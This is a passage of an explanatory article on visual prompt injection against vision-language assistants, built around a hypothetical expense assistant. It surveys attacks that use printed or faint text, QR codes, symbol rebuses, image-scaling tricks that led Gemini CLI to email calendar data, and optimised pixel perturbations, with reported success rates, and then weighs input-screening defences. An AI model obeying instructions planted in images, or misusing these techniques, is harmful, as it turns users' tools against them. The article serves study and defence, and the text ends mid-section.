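# Instructions hidden in images: visual and symbolic prompt injection, and the case for controls on outputs

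## How an assistant reads a picture and acts on it

A vision-language model takes images and text together and produces text. The current Claude, GPT and Gemini models all work this way. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by adding a harness, which is software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and enforces limits on them. People give these assistants receipts, screenshots, contracts and web pages, and strangers produced much of the content. Any input that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for is untrusted content. Prompt injection is untrusted content that makes a model do something its user did not ask for. In visual prompt injection, an image, a screenshot or a camera view carries that content.

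Suppose a company gives its staff an expense assistant that can call a payment tool, which needs a payee, an account and an amount. An employee photographs a supplier's invoice for 480 pounds and uploads the picture with a typed request. Whoever printed the invoice cannot log in to the assistant or type to it, but chose every mark on the paper. How much those marks can affect what the assistant does depends on the steps between taking the photograph and calling the payment tool.

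### From pixels to a sequence

Before the model processes a picture, the provider's software fits it to a size limit. For Claude, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the software divides the picture into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and, on the standard tier, allows at most 1,568 patches and at most 1,568 pixels along either side. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Neither side is too long, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so the software shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels and adds a thin strip of padding, which brings it to 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches. Newer Claude models allow 4,784 patches, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and would take the same page at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Under its published formula, the same page needs 1,632 patches, and GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 at its "high" detail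 setting.

So the model may process a smaller picture than the one the employee saw. Both companies also state that their models do not process image metadata, so an instruction hidden in the file's properties would not reach the model unless the harness extracted it separately.

A component called a vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a projection step converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how this works in Meta's Llama 4. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), leaves placeholders where the picture belongs, and replaces each placeholder with an image vector. The model then processes the text and image together as one sequence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes the same joining of image and text vectors in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and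 Gemma 3. According to *ReToken* (2026), the usual order is the system text, then all the image tokens, then the question, then the point where the model begins its answer. In the expense assistant, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, followed by well over a thousand vectors for the invoice and perhaps a dozen tokens for the request.

Researchers do not fully agree on where in the model images and text meet. In NVIDIA's account, they interact from the earliest layers, and the model represents an image patch showing "STOP" on a sign similarly to the typed word. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, found that visual features bypass the early layers and enter at the intermediate layers, which handle meaning. The difference matters little for security, because in both accounts the same layers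 eventually process printed and typed words.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's image-recognition model CLIP had learned to read and that written words could mislead it. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note on it with the word "iPod".

Some assistants still use an older method that first converts the picture to text with optical character recognition (OCR) or a captioning program, but this does not remove the difficulty. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists OCR output and captions, along with retrieved documents and tool results, among the untrusted material that systems mix with trusted instructions.

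### Why nothing reliably marks the invoice as data

Developers try to label the parts of the sequence with software that wraps each one in role tags, special markers that distinguish the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own output and tool results. They then train the model to give some roles priority over others.

Even a correct tag is not much help with the invoice. In the request format that Anthropic documents, an uploaded image sits inside the user's message, beside the typed request. The tag "user" correctly identifies who uploaded the picture, but no tag records that the supplier wrote the words on it. Images can also arrive inside a tool result, as screenshots do, where the label at least indicates an outside source.

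In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models respect that label. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the tags determined how the models represented the speaker, the probe's "user" reading should have fallen to about zero. Instead, it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent across four models, and the "tool" reading never passed 20 per cent. The "user" reading also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials with a planted command to leak a file, the agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the probe rated the command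 least user-like and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most user-like.

These experiments used text, on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so applying their results to pictures is an inference. It seems a fair one, because image and text share a sequence. In a more direct test, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) found in *Seeing Through Conflicts* that training a model on text to prioritize higher-ranking instructions transferred only partly to instructions inside images.

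In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model does not distinguish data from instructions internally, since "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

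Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing boundary into a quantity. Treat the model *g* as a function with an instruction slot and a data slot. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, and compare what the model does when *x* sits in the data with what it does when *x* sits in the instructions:

separation(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

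D measures how far apart the two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply joins its two inputs together scores zero, because moving *x* changes nothing. To estimate the score, the team inserted extra requests whose answers would be easy to spot in the output. In one case, the model had to classify the sentiment of a passage that contained an inserted question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had answered the question instead of treating it as text to classify. On a set of 9,160 such cases, no model achieved high separation, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either barely helped or made the model less useful. These were text tests on models that are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to a current assistant, but the definition still applies.

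Models do not follow every instruction they read. In Ye and colleagues' baseline test, an ordinary fake command in a web page succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts on one model and at most 2 per cent on each of the others. Models learn a tendency to follow the user's instructions over planted ones, and training can strengthen it. But unlike a parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands by design, this tendency can still fail on the next input.

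### From text to a payment

The model acts by producing a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a function and gives its arguments. For the invoice, the call would name the payment tool and give the payee, the account and the figure 480. The model cannot move the money itself, because it "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness takes the values from the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until it stops requesting tools.

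The invoice can therefore affect the company's bank account only through that short piece of structured text, so the text is a convenient place to put a check. But the call contains only a name and some values. It does not record whether the account number came from the employee's request, the company's supplier list or a line at the foot of the photograph.

The harness also enforces permission rules, and the model does not, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule pauses it for a person, and a deny rule blocks it. Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules. A prompt can affect which calls the model attempts, but it does not change the rules. Developers who build on the same software can add their own approval step, though Anthropic warns that calls already approved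 by an earlier rule skip it. Below these rules there may be a sandbox, which the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code describes as a boundary that the operating system enforces on shell commands. A UT Austin lecture reduces the subject to what the assistant can touch and when it must ask.

The weak point is that the harness checks the call against the user's permissions, even when someone else's words prompted it. David C calls a model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can steer into using them. The supplier cannot log in to the company's bank, but can steer the expense assistant, which has access, into sending the bank a valid request.

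### Whose instruction is it?

If the employee writes an instruction on the invoice before photographing it, hoping to get round the company's spending rules, the user is the attacker and the picture is another way of typing. This is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants an instruction in content that somebody else will ask it to process. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives examples of both. In the direct case, an attacker types commands into a customer-support chatbot to reach private data. In the indirect case, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and instructions planted in the page cause the conversation to leak. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues with extending it to images and sound.

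Under the definition given at the start, only the indirect kind counts as prompt injection, since a cheating employee did ask for the result. The distinction also affects what the evidence shows. Sansoterra and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on pictures of the user's own request. Their results bear on whether a model applies its rules to words in a picture, but only indirectly on whether it ignores instructions a stranger put there.

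No one can tell from the picture alone whether an instruction in it should be followed. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that a sentence in a document asking the reader to send a report somewhere is mere content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the document's instructions carried out. Invoices are an awkward case because nearly all of them contain an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date. An employee adopts that instruction by typing "pay this", but not by typing "file this".

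### What the image might change, and what "silently" means

The most obvious target is the user's task. The employee asks the assistant to record the invoice, and something in the picture leads the model to pay it as well. Chang and colleagues define this kind of effect to include adding an action as well as removing, replacing or reordering the ones the user intended.

An image might also change the permissions, but only indirectly, because the harness, not the model, stores the rules. The image would have to lead the model to request a call that edits those rules, or lead a person to grant a standing approval. In Claude Code, a user who answers a prompt about a shell command with "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to future sessions. The equivalent here would be an entry that makes the supplier a pre-approved payee, which would stay in effect long after the invoice was dealt with.

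An attacker can also target the tool arguments, the values inside the call. The employee asks for the payment and the assistant makes one payment, but it goes to the wrong account or is for the wrong amount, such as 4,800 pounds. A check on which tools ran, and in what order, would not detect this. The company loses the money whether this is invoice fraud or prompt injection, and the boundary between the two is unclear because the invoice is supposed to supply these values. If a fraudster prints a false account number in the usual place and the model copies it, that is ordinary invoice fraud, and a human clerk might have done the same. It becomes prompt injection when something in the picture makes the model depart from what the employee asked for, for example by entering an account other than the one the invoice gives for the supplier.

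Any of these changes might happen "silently", a word that covers three separate claims. One is that a person looking at the picture cannot see the instruction. Chang and colleagues say this depends on the view, because the model may receive content that the user's screen leaves out. They also distinguish visibility from legibility, since a coded string in plain sight is visible even if nobody can read it. Print, QR codes, symbols and altered pixels differ a good deal in both visibility and legibility.

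The assistant may instead leave the action out of its reply, so a correct-looking answer does not rule out a side effect. It may truthfully say that it has filed the invoice but not mention the payment. Chang and colleagues give the example of a report that goes to the user's supervisor, as requested, but also to an attacker.

An action can also be unapproved, meaning that the harness ran the call without anyone's approval. That depends far more on the company's settings than on the picture. If the company lets payments under 500 pounds through automatically, no person will review a call for 480, whether or not it is legitimate. An instruction in large black type could therefore lead to a payment that is both unmentioned and unapproved, while a payment triggered by an instruction that no person could see might still be held for approval.

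## Printed text, QR codes, symbols and altered pixels

### Printed and on-screen text

The simplest way to put an instruction on an invoice is to print it there. The model then only has to read it, and reading is what people use these assistants for. Demonstrations began in 2023, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 vision, and the programmer Simon Willison collected several on his blog. In one, Meet Patel asked GPT-4 to describe a picture that contained only a written instruction to greet the user instead, and GPT-4 gave the greeting. Johann Rehberger's example was more worrying because his picture, a cartoon robot with speech bubbles, contained an instruction to send a summary of the conversation to an outside web address.

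Models can read very small print. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested seven recent models on random five-character codes in ten sizes. On an image 2,048 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes when the capitals were 4.4 pixels tall. On an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, that is less than a millimetre, or about a third of the height of capitals in ordinary ten-point type. No model read any codes correctly when the text was less than half that model's readable size, and the readable size grows as the service shrinks the picture. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet needed capitals 12 pixels tall. An assistant that zooms in on parts of a large image recovers much of the lost detail, presumably including any small print an attacker has planted. Vohra and Xu studied accuracy rather than attacks, so their figures don't show whether a model will obey instructions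 it can read.

An attacker can also keep the text large and make it faint. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes an attack on Comet, an AI browser, that used text in a colour people could hardly distinguish from its background. When the user took a screenshot of the page, Comet passed the text to the model without separating it from the user's question, and the model followed the text's instructions using the browser's tools. Brave could not determine whether Comet had used OCR, because the program is not open source. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports the same weakness in systems that do use OCR, where later stages can treat the OCR output as trusted prompt text.

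Attacks using faint or distorted text have been demonstrated more often than measured. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), text blended into photographs succeeded in up to 64 per cent of attempts against GPT-4-turbo, a model now several generations old. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg of Cisco varied font sizes and visual conditions in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026). They related an attack's success to how closely the vector for an image of text matched the vector for the same text typed.

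Whether anyone notices the text also depends on where people look. According to Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga put instructions in an image file instead of in lines of code, which exploited a gap in what AI assistants examine when they review code. A model can also receive printed text through a camera. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie in which misleading text in the surroundings hijacked the decisions of autonomous systems. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the same route, which doesn't require the attacker to type to the system or send it a file.

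Of all the carriers, printed text has the strongest evidence, since it has worked on commercial products, in screenshots and in front of cameras. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found that on large models it had advantages over attacks that calculate changes to individual pixels, and that it needed little computing power. But a model that reads an instruction may still ignore it, and getting a model to write a greeting is much easier than getting it to make a payment. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used images to get exact harmful outputs from commercial models, but found that earlier visual attacks were much weaker at this.

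### QR codes

An instruction hidden in a QR code works only if something decodes the pattern and the model then acts on the text or web address inside. It matters whether the model or a tool does the decoding.

A model that decodes a QR code itself must recover a grid of hundreds of black and white squares almost exactly, undo the masking that the QR standard applies to them and turn the result into characters. Recognising a word requires less precision, because a blurred letter rarely changes the meaning. There is little direct evidence on whether current models can decode QR codes this way. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT cannot process QR codes from images. One complaint is weak evidence, and it may describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

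Decoding with a tool is much more dependable. Apple's *BarcodeReaderTool* describes a component for version 27 of the company's operating systems that developers can attach to a language model. When the model encounters an image containing a machine-readable code, it can call the tool to get the code's type and decoded content. A model that can run programs could presumably do the same with an ordinary decoding library.

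When a tool decodes a QR code, the text enters the conversation labelled as a tool result, though Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that the label offers little protection. Decoding may also make text look more trustworthy. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) describes a text-based attack in which the attacker encrypts instructions and persuades the assistant to decrypt them with its own code tool. The assistant may then treat the result as trustworthy internal information. A decoded QR code could have the same effect, though this is only an analogy.

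If the QR code contains a web address, the assistant also needs a tool that can open it. The injection is then ordinary text on a web page, which the page's owner can change after somebody has checked it. The harness can also intervene by refusing to open the address.

A person looking at the invoice can see the code but cannot tell what it contains. *ALFA* (2026), a paper on QR code phishing, describes artistic codes that are almost unidentifiable by eye because their squares are blended into a picture. Nobody would need to disguise a code on an invoice, though, since some suppliers print one with the payment details in it. An employee who checks the printed account number against the company's records would still not know the account number in the code.

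Injection through a QR code is plausible, because decoding tools exist and models sometimes follow instructions in tool results, but no published study appears to measure how often an assistant decodes a QR code in a picture and then follows an instruction inside it. The better-documented attacks use QR codes to deceive the user instead. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a flaw called ChatGPhish let an attacker's web page place a QR code in ChatGPT's answer. The attacker hoped the user would scan it with a phone and so bypass the filters on a work computer, which doesn't require the model to decode the QR code.

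### Symbols

Pictures can stand for words, as they do in a rebus. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, gave a model images of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model interpreted the sequence as "print hello world" and wrote the program. Images of a sleeping person, a dot and a stopwatch produced code for a sleep timer. NVIDIA also used icons for commands. A cat followed by a document became the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a bin followed by a document became a command to delete one.

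For this to work, the model has to recognise each object, match it to the right word, interpret the words together as a command and act on it. The picture of a cat is a pun on the command `cat`, which is short for "concatenate". A person can see the icons but may take them for decoration, and a filter that searches the image for suspicious words will find none.

NVIDIA attributes the attack to early fusion, the mixing of image and text from a model's first layers. On this account, if a picture of a printer and the word "print" have similar vectors, a model can process a row of pictures as it would a sentence. The demonstrations fit that account but do not test it, because NVIDIA did not compare models with and without early fusion. NVIDIA's post also offers a simpler explanation. One model displayed the reasoning step "Deciphering image puzzles", and NVIDIA notes that developers train models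 to solve such puzzles. A model could reach the same answer without early fusion by first describing the icons in words and then reasoning about the description.

The larger gap is that NVIDIA describes no demonstration in which the user had asked for something else. The post also gives no success rates. A model given only a puzzle may reasonably treat solving it as the task. Under the definition of prompt injection used here, a harder test would have an employee ask the assistant to file an invoice with a row of icons in the margin that suggests deleting the file. NVIDIA showed that models can turn pictures into commands, which is necessary for such an attack, but not that the pictures can override a user's request. *Unvalidated Trust* reports that small visual cues can shift a model's interpretation, but it also gives no success rate.

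Symbols are also imprecise. An icon can suggest "pay" or "delete", but it probably could not specify an eight-digit account number without including digits, which are printed text. Symbolic injection therefore seems better suited to triggering an action the assistant already has the details for than to supplying a new payee. NVIDIA nonetheless concludes from its demonstrations that defenders should concentrate on the model's outputs.

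### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

An image can also look harmless at full size and contain readable text only after the provider's software has reduced it.

Software that reduces a picture from 12 pixels square to 3 pixels square divides it into nine blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and chooses one colour for each block. The crudest method, called nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. A white picture could contain five scattered black pixels, each in the position that the software copies from its block. At full size, they look like dust among the 144 pixels. In the reduced picture, five of the nine pixels are black, and if they fill the top row and the rest of the middle column, they form a letter T.

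The outcome depends on how the software shrinks the image. Averaging each block would mix one black pixel with 15 white ones, giving a brightness of 239 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the T would almost vanish. Many programs use bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others. By changing mainly the heavily weighted pixels, an attacker can alter the small picture far more than the large one. The attacker has to know which method the target uses, and implementations differ between software libraries.

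Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes the security company's 2025 attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user gave the assistant an ordinary-looking image. When the software shrank the image, an instruction became legible in the smaller copy, and the model followed it. The model used tools from Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

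Two conditions kept the user from noticing the attack. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the reduced image, so the user could not see the instruction. The researchers had also connected Zapier with its default configuration, which set the `trust` option to true and so automatically approved every call to Zapier's tools. Without that setting, Gemini CLI would have asked before sending the email, and the user might have noticed that a question about a picture didn't require one.

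Trail of Bits also reported success with Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one. The company gave no success rates, so its results show that the attack was possible on several real products but not how reliably it worked.

Google did not accept that this was a vulnerability. According to *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary, Google said the attack needs a user to override Gemini CLI's safe default settings. Trail of Bits said it had used a default configuration. Both can be right, because that configuration was Zapier's default, which was more permissive than Google's. A user who copies in a tool supplier's settings may never realise that they have switched off the confirmations.

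Gemini CLI's documented permissions now differ from the 2025 set-up. *Trusted Folders* states that the program will not connect to tool servers like Zapier's in a folder that the user has not marked as trusted. A copy of the Gemini CLI documentation adds that in such a folder the program asks before it runs any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval elsewhere. These general safeguards do not address image scaling itself. They also stop applying once the user trusts the folder, so the program could still process an image saved there with a tool server connected and automatic approval on.

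Trail of Bits recommended that providers limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and show users a preview when shrinking is unavoidable. Vohra and Xu's measurements from November 2026 indicate that services differ in how far they follow the first recommendation. At their default setting, the two OpenAI models they tested keep images at full size and reject any that are too large, including a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels. Claude shrinks oversized images by default, though developers can set Anthropic's API to reject them instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash appears to reduce large images to somewhere between 2,300 and 2,600 pixels on the long side.

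Higher size limits leave less room for hidden text, even when images are still shrunk. Under Claude's older limit, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is reduced to 1,270 by 952, so each new pixel combines about ten original ones. Newer Claude models receive the photograph at 2,212 by 1,659, with about three original pixels in each new one. That should make text harder to hide, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 attacks on these newer models. A developer's own harness may also shrink an image before sending it to the provider, and the provider's higher limits then offer no protection.

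### Pixel changes too small to notice

The scaling attack exploits ordinary software that handles the image before it reaches the model. Other attacks exploit how the model itself processes an image, and the altered image need not contain text that is legible at any size.

Suppose that the attacker has a copy of the model. For every pixel, they can calculate whether making it slightly lighter or darker would make a chosen output more likely. They adjust all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, recalculate and repeat. In symbols, given an image *x*, a user's request *p* and a target output *y*, the attacker searches for a change *δ* that makes

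log P( *y* | *x* + *δ*, *p* )

as large as possible, while no colour value in the image changes by more than a limit *ε*. Researchers often set *ε* at 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6 per cent of the range. Each change is tiny, but an image has hundreds of thousands of colour values, and their effects on the model add up. Scientific American reported on a desktop wallpaper made on this principle, which looks normal to a person but can steer an AI agent that takes screenshots of the desktop. Agents built on open models are the most exposed, because an attacker can examine how those models process images.

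Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker cannot make this calculation on them directly. They can instead optimise the image on one or more public models, called surrogates, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the secret model. Transfer sometimes works because models trained on similar pictures tend to represent them in similar ways. The general impression of an image transfers more easily than an exact sentence, because the wording depends on details that differ between models.

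Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many published success rates obscure this difference by counting any disturbed output as a successful attack. They measured disturbance and injection separately. For each of seven target phrases, they made altered versions of seven pictures, asked small open models 15 harmless questions about each picture, and compared the answers with those for the unaltered pictures. This produced 6,615 pairs of answers from four models.

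The wording of 66.4 per cent of the answers changed, according to an automatic comparison. Only 50 of the 6,615 answers, or 0.756 per cent, contained even a loose trace of the attacker's target, and two contained the exact target phrase. Answers from BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, never changed, while those from the other three models changed in almost every case. BLIP-2 compresses a picture into only 32 vectors before the language model receives it, which may remove the alterations, though Liu and Lao did not establish the cause.

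Both exact hits involved a web address. A phrase meant to override the model's instructions did not appear in any answer. Documents were somewhat more susceptible than most photographs. One altered shipping bill led a model to describe a payment receipt with a made-up account number and bank details. In an expense assistant, an invented account number would be harmful, but it would not send the attacker any money because the attacker did not choose it.

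A better attack could exceed these low rates. Liu and Lao transferred the target onto each picture with AnyAttack, an existing noise generator, which they found tended to lose the exact wording. Other researchers got equally poor results with AnyAttack on commercial models, but much better results with their own method.

That method comes from *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It combines very faint text with calculated pixel changes and keeps the total change within the same limit of 16. The team optimised images on public vision encoders, then tested them on four commercial models in two tasks of 100 images each. In the first task, the user asked for a caption and the attacker wanted a short recommendation, such as a suggestion to search for a particular website. In the second, the user asked a question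 about a picture and the attacker wanted a fixed wrong answer. An AI judge scored the output's similarity to the target from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

| Model | Caption: success rate | Caption: average similarity | Question: success rate | Question: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
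| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

Success means different things in the two tasks. For the questions, the average similarity almost equals the success rate, so a success was nearly always a close match to the target. For the captions, even if every failure scored zero, the successes on GPT-4o would have an average similarity of only about 0.46. Most of them were therefore partial matches at best, although the paper describes this criterion as requiring the exact sentence. In larger tests with 1,000 images, success rates were similar for GPT-5 and somewhat lower for GPT-4o and Gemini.

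When Ding and colleagues removed the faint text, the caption success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74 to 54 per cent. The text alone had little influence unless someone asked the model whether the picture contained text. The attack thus relies partly on printed text, at a contrast too low for most people to notice, and the pixel changes strengthen its effect on the model. It shows that covert changes can transfer to commercial models and make them produce a short chosen phrase, though results differed greatly between Claude and the others. All four models are now at least a generation behind the current ones, and the attack was designed to produce sentences, not tool calls.

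Changing a model's task is more ambitious than changing its answer. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, judged that an altered image might not give precise enough control, so their attack also changed the user's typed command and the documents that the agent consulted. A supplier who can only send an invoice could not make those extra changes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, then changed the task by altering only the image. They aimed their changes at the middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the request, and got models to perform the attacker's task in 66.36 per cent of trials without access to those models' internals. Four earlier methods succeeded less often, by an average of 49 percentage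 points.

However, Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the user's exact request in advance. A supplier can guess that somebody will ask an assistant to record or pay an invoice, but probably can't guess the exact wording.

The supplier must also get the altered pixels to the model intact. An emailed image file can preserve them exactly. If the employee photographs a paper invoice, the printer, lighting and camera all change the colour values, often by more than the supplier did. These changes would also easily disrupt patterns designed for one particular method of shrinking images. Both attacks are therefore a greater concern for files and screenshots than for photographs of paper, where ordinary printed text would work better for an attacker.

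## The case for screening images before the model reads them

Input screening means inspecting or altering an image before the model acts on it. In the expense assistant, the harness would send every invoice to a filter and pass only the accepted ones to the model.

If the filter rejects an image, the model never processes the instruction planted in it, so the image can do no harm, however well the developer trained the model or however loosely the company set its permissions. A filter can also work with any model, because it needs only the picture. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that receives only the raw screenshot, so a company could keep using it after switching to another provider's model. If the filter only inspects images, a clean invoice reaches the model unchanged, and the employee gets the same answer as without the filter.

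Some evidence also supports making detection a separate job. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them found on live websites, and made a clean copy of each. On the test pages, fifteen models tried to spot injections in one run and carried out an ordinary task in another. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model flagged that page when it only had to look for attacks. The figure probably overstates how well the models recognised attacks, because some flagged almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged 69 per cent of the clean pages. The comparison used pages converted to text, so it is only indirectly relevant to images.

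*Image-based Prompt Injection* adds that when attackers make text fainter, people are less likely to notice it, but it is also less likely to work on the model. Even modest screening could therefore help. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including manipulated images, though it states that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

### Extracting the text and classifying it

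The most direct method is to run OCR on the image and pass the extracted text to a classifier, which checks whether any of it is an instruction aimed at the assistant. The classifier can be a list of suspicious phrases, a small trained model or a large language model.

The harness may then block the image, but some designs still let it through. *Repeat-After-Me* describes three arrangements in which the model receives the original image along with text that GPT-5-mini extracted from it. In one, GPT-5-mini omits anything that looks like an injection. Another also warns the model to ignore instructions that appear only in the image. The third keeps all the text but labels it as untrusted data. Since the planted words still reach the model in the image, all three depend on the model ignoring them. A stricter harness could pass on only the filtered text, but the model would then not see the invoice's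 layout, stamps and signatures.

The classifier can check only the words that OCR recovers. To find faint text, SnapGuard runs OCR twice, the second time with the nearly white parts of the screenshot inverted. Without the inversion, its detection rate fell from 66 to 57 per cent. Even so, Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the model may be able to read an image that OCR cannot.

Recognising an attack in the recovered words is difficult too. Du and colleagues extracted text from images produced by eight kinds of attack and ran five existing text detectors on it. The best caught 29 per cent on average, and none of the others caught more than 7 per cent. Some of the attacks used altered pixels, so there may have been no words to find, but the best detector also missed every malicious pop-up. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that detectors relied heavily on explicit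 commands. When they rewrote injected forum posts to remove the direct command but keep the same aim, one leading method's detection rate fell from 70 to 36 per cent.

A filter also cannot reject every image that contains an instruction, because a robot may need to obey a warning sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) therefore tests helpful text in scenes as well as misleading text.

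### Decoding QR codes and checking where they lead

Email companies already screen QR codes. Microsoft detects a code in a message, extracts the web address and runs it through the filters it uses for ordinary links. It can also open the address in a sandbox, and it blocks malicious messages before delivery. A harness could do the same with a QR code on an uploaded invoice, and send any plain text in the code to a text classifier.

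In November 2024, Microsoft reported that the number of QR phishing attempts it blocked had fallen from a peak of 3 million a day to 200,000. The company took this as a sign that attackers were moving on, but a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer. SC Media later reported that Microsoft's detections had risen from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March, or about 600,000 a day.

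Attackers adapted by drawing QR codes in unusual colours or building them out of tables, and using addresses that redirect to other sites. *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* (2025) proposes classifying codes by their pattern of squares, without decoding them. This avoids visiting a hostile site, but the pattern for a shortened link does not show where the link finally leads.

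All these figures concern email aimed at people, and nobody seems to have published a test of such checks on images before a vision-language model reads them. The checks may transfer poorly, because link filters look for sites that steal passwords or spread malware, but an instruction to an assistant could appear in a comment on a respectable forum.

### Degrading the image, or showing it to the user

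A defender can also alter every image without judging whether it is malicious. The pixel changes an attacker calculates are fragile, so compressing or blurring the image may destroy them. A more elaborate method, diffusion purification, adds random noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which redraws the image without the attacker's pattern.

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that purification stopped every pixel attack tried on four open models. However, three of those models kept only 67 to 70 per cent of their usual scores, averaged over thirteen benchmarks of ordinary tasks. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, because purification redraws the image and erases fine text, which could include the account number on an invoice. The paper's own defence intervenes only when an answer appears to depend on abnormal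 features of the image, and it kept at least 96 per cent of the usual scores. But it works on the model's internal activations, which a company that rents access to Claude or GPT cannot reach.

Resizing is a riskier way to degrade an image because it enables the scaling attack described earlier. Trail of Bits advises against searching for the safest resizing algorithm, since attacks are not limited to the common algorithms. It prefers limiting upload size or, failing that, previewing exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools.

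A preview would expose an instruction that appears only in the smaller copy, without reducing the model's accuracy, but only if someone looks at it. An employee uploading one invoice might check it, but nobody is watching an agent that takes a screenshot at every step. A preview also reveals little when the person cannot interpret what it shows, as with a QR code or a pattern of tiny pixel changes.

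### Comparing the image with text

The Cisco study by Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg suggests a signal that takes less computation. An embedding model converts an image or a passage of text into a vector, called an embedding, and places items with similar meanings close together. If an image's embedding is close to that of the text printed in it, a vision-language model can presumably read that text.

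Balakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and printed each in black on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They used twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels and tested four models. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any information that could help with the harmful request. The table gives the success rates for six of the font sizes and for the same prompts entered as text.

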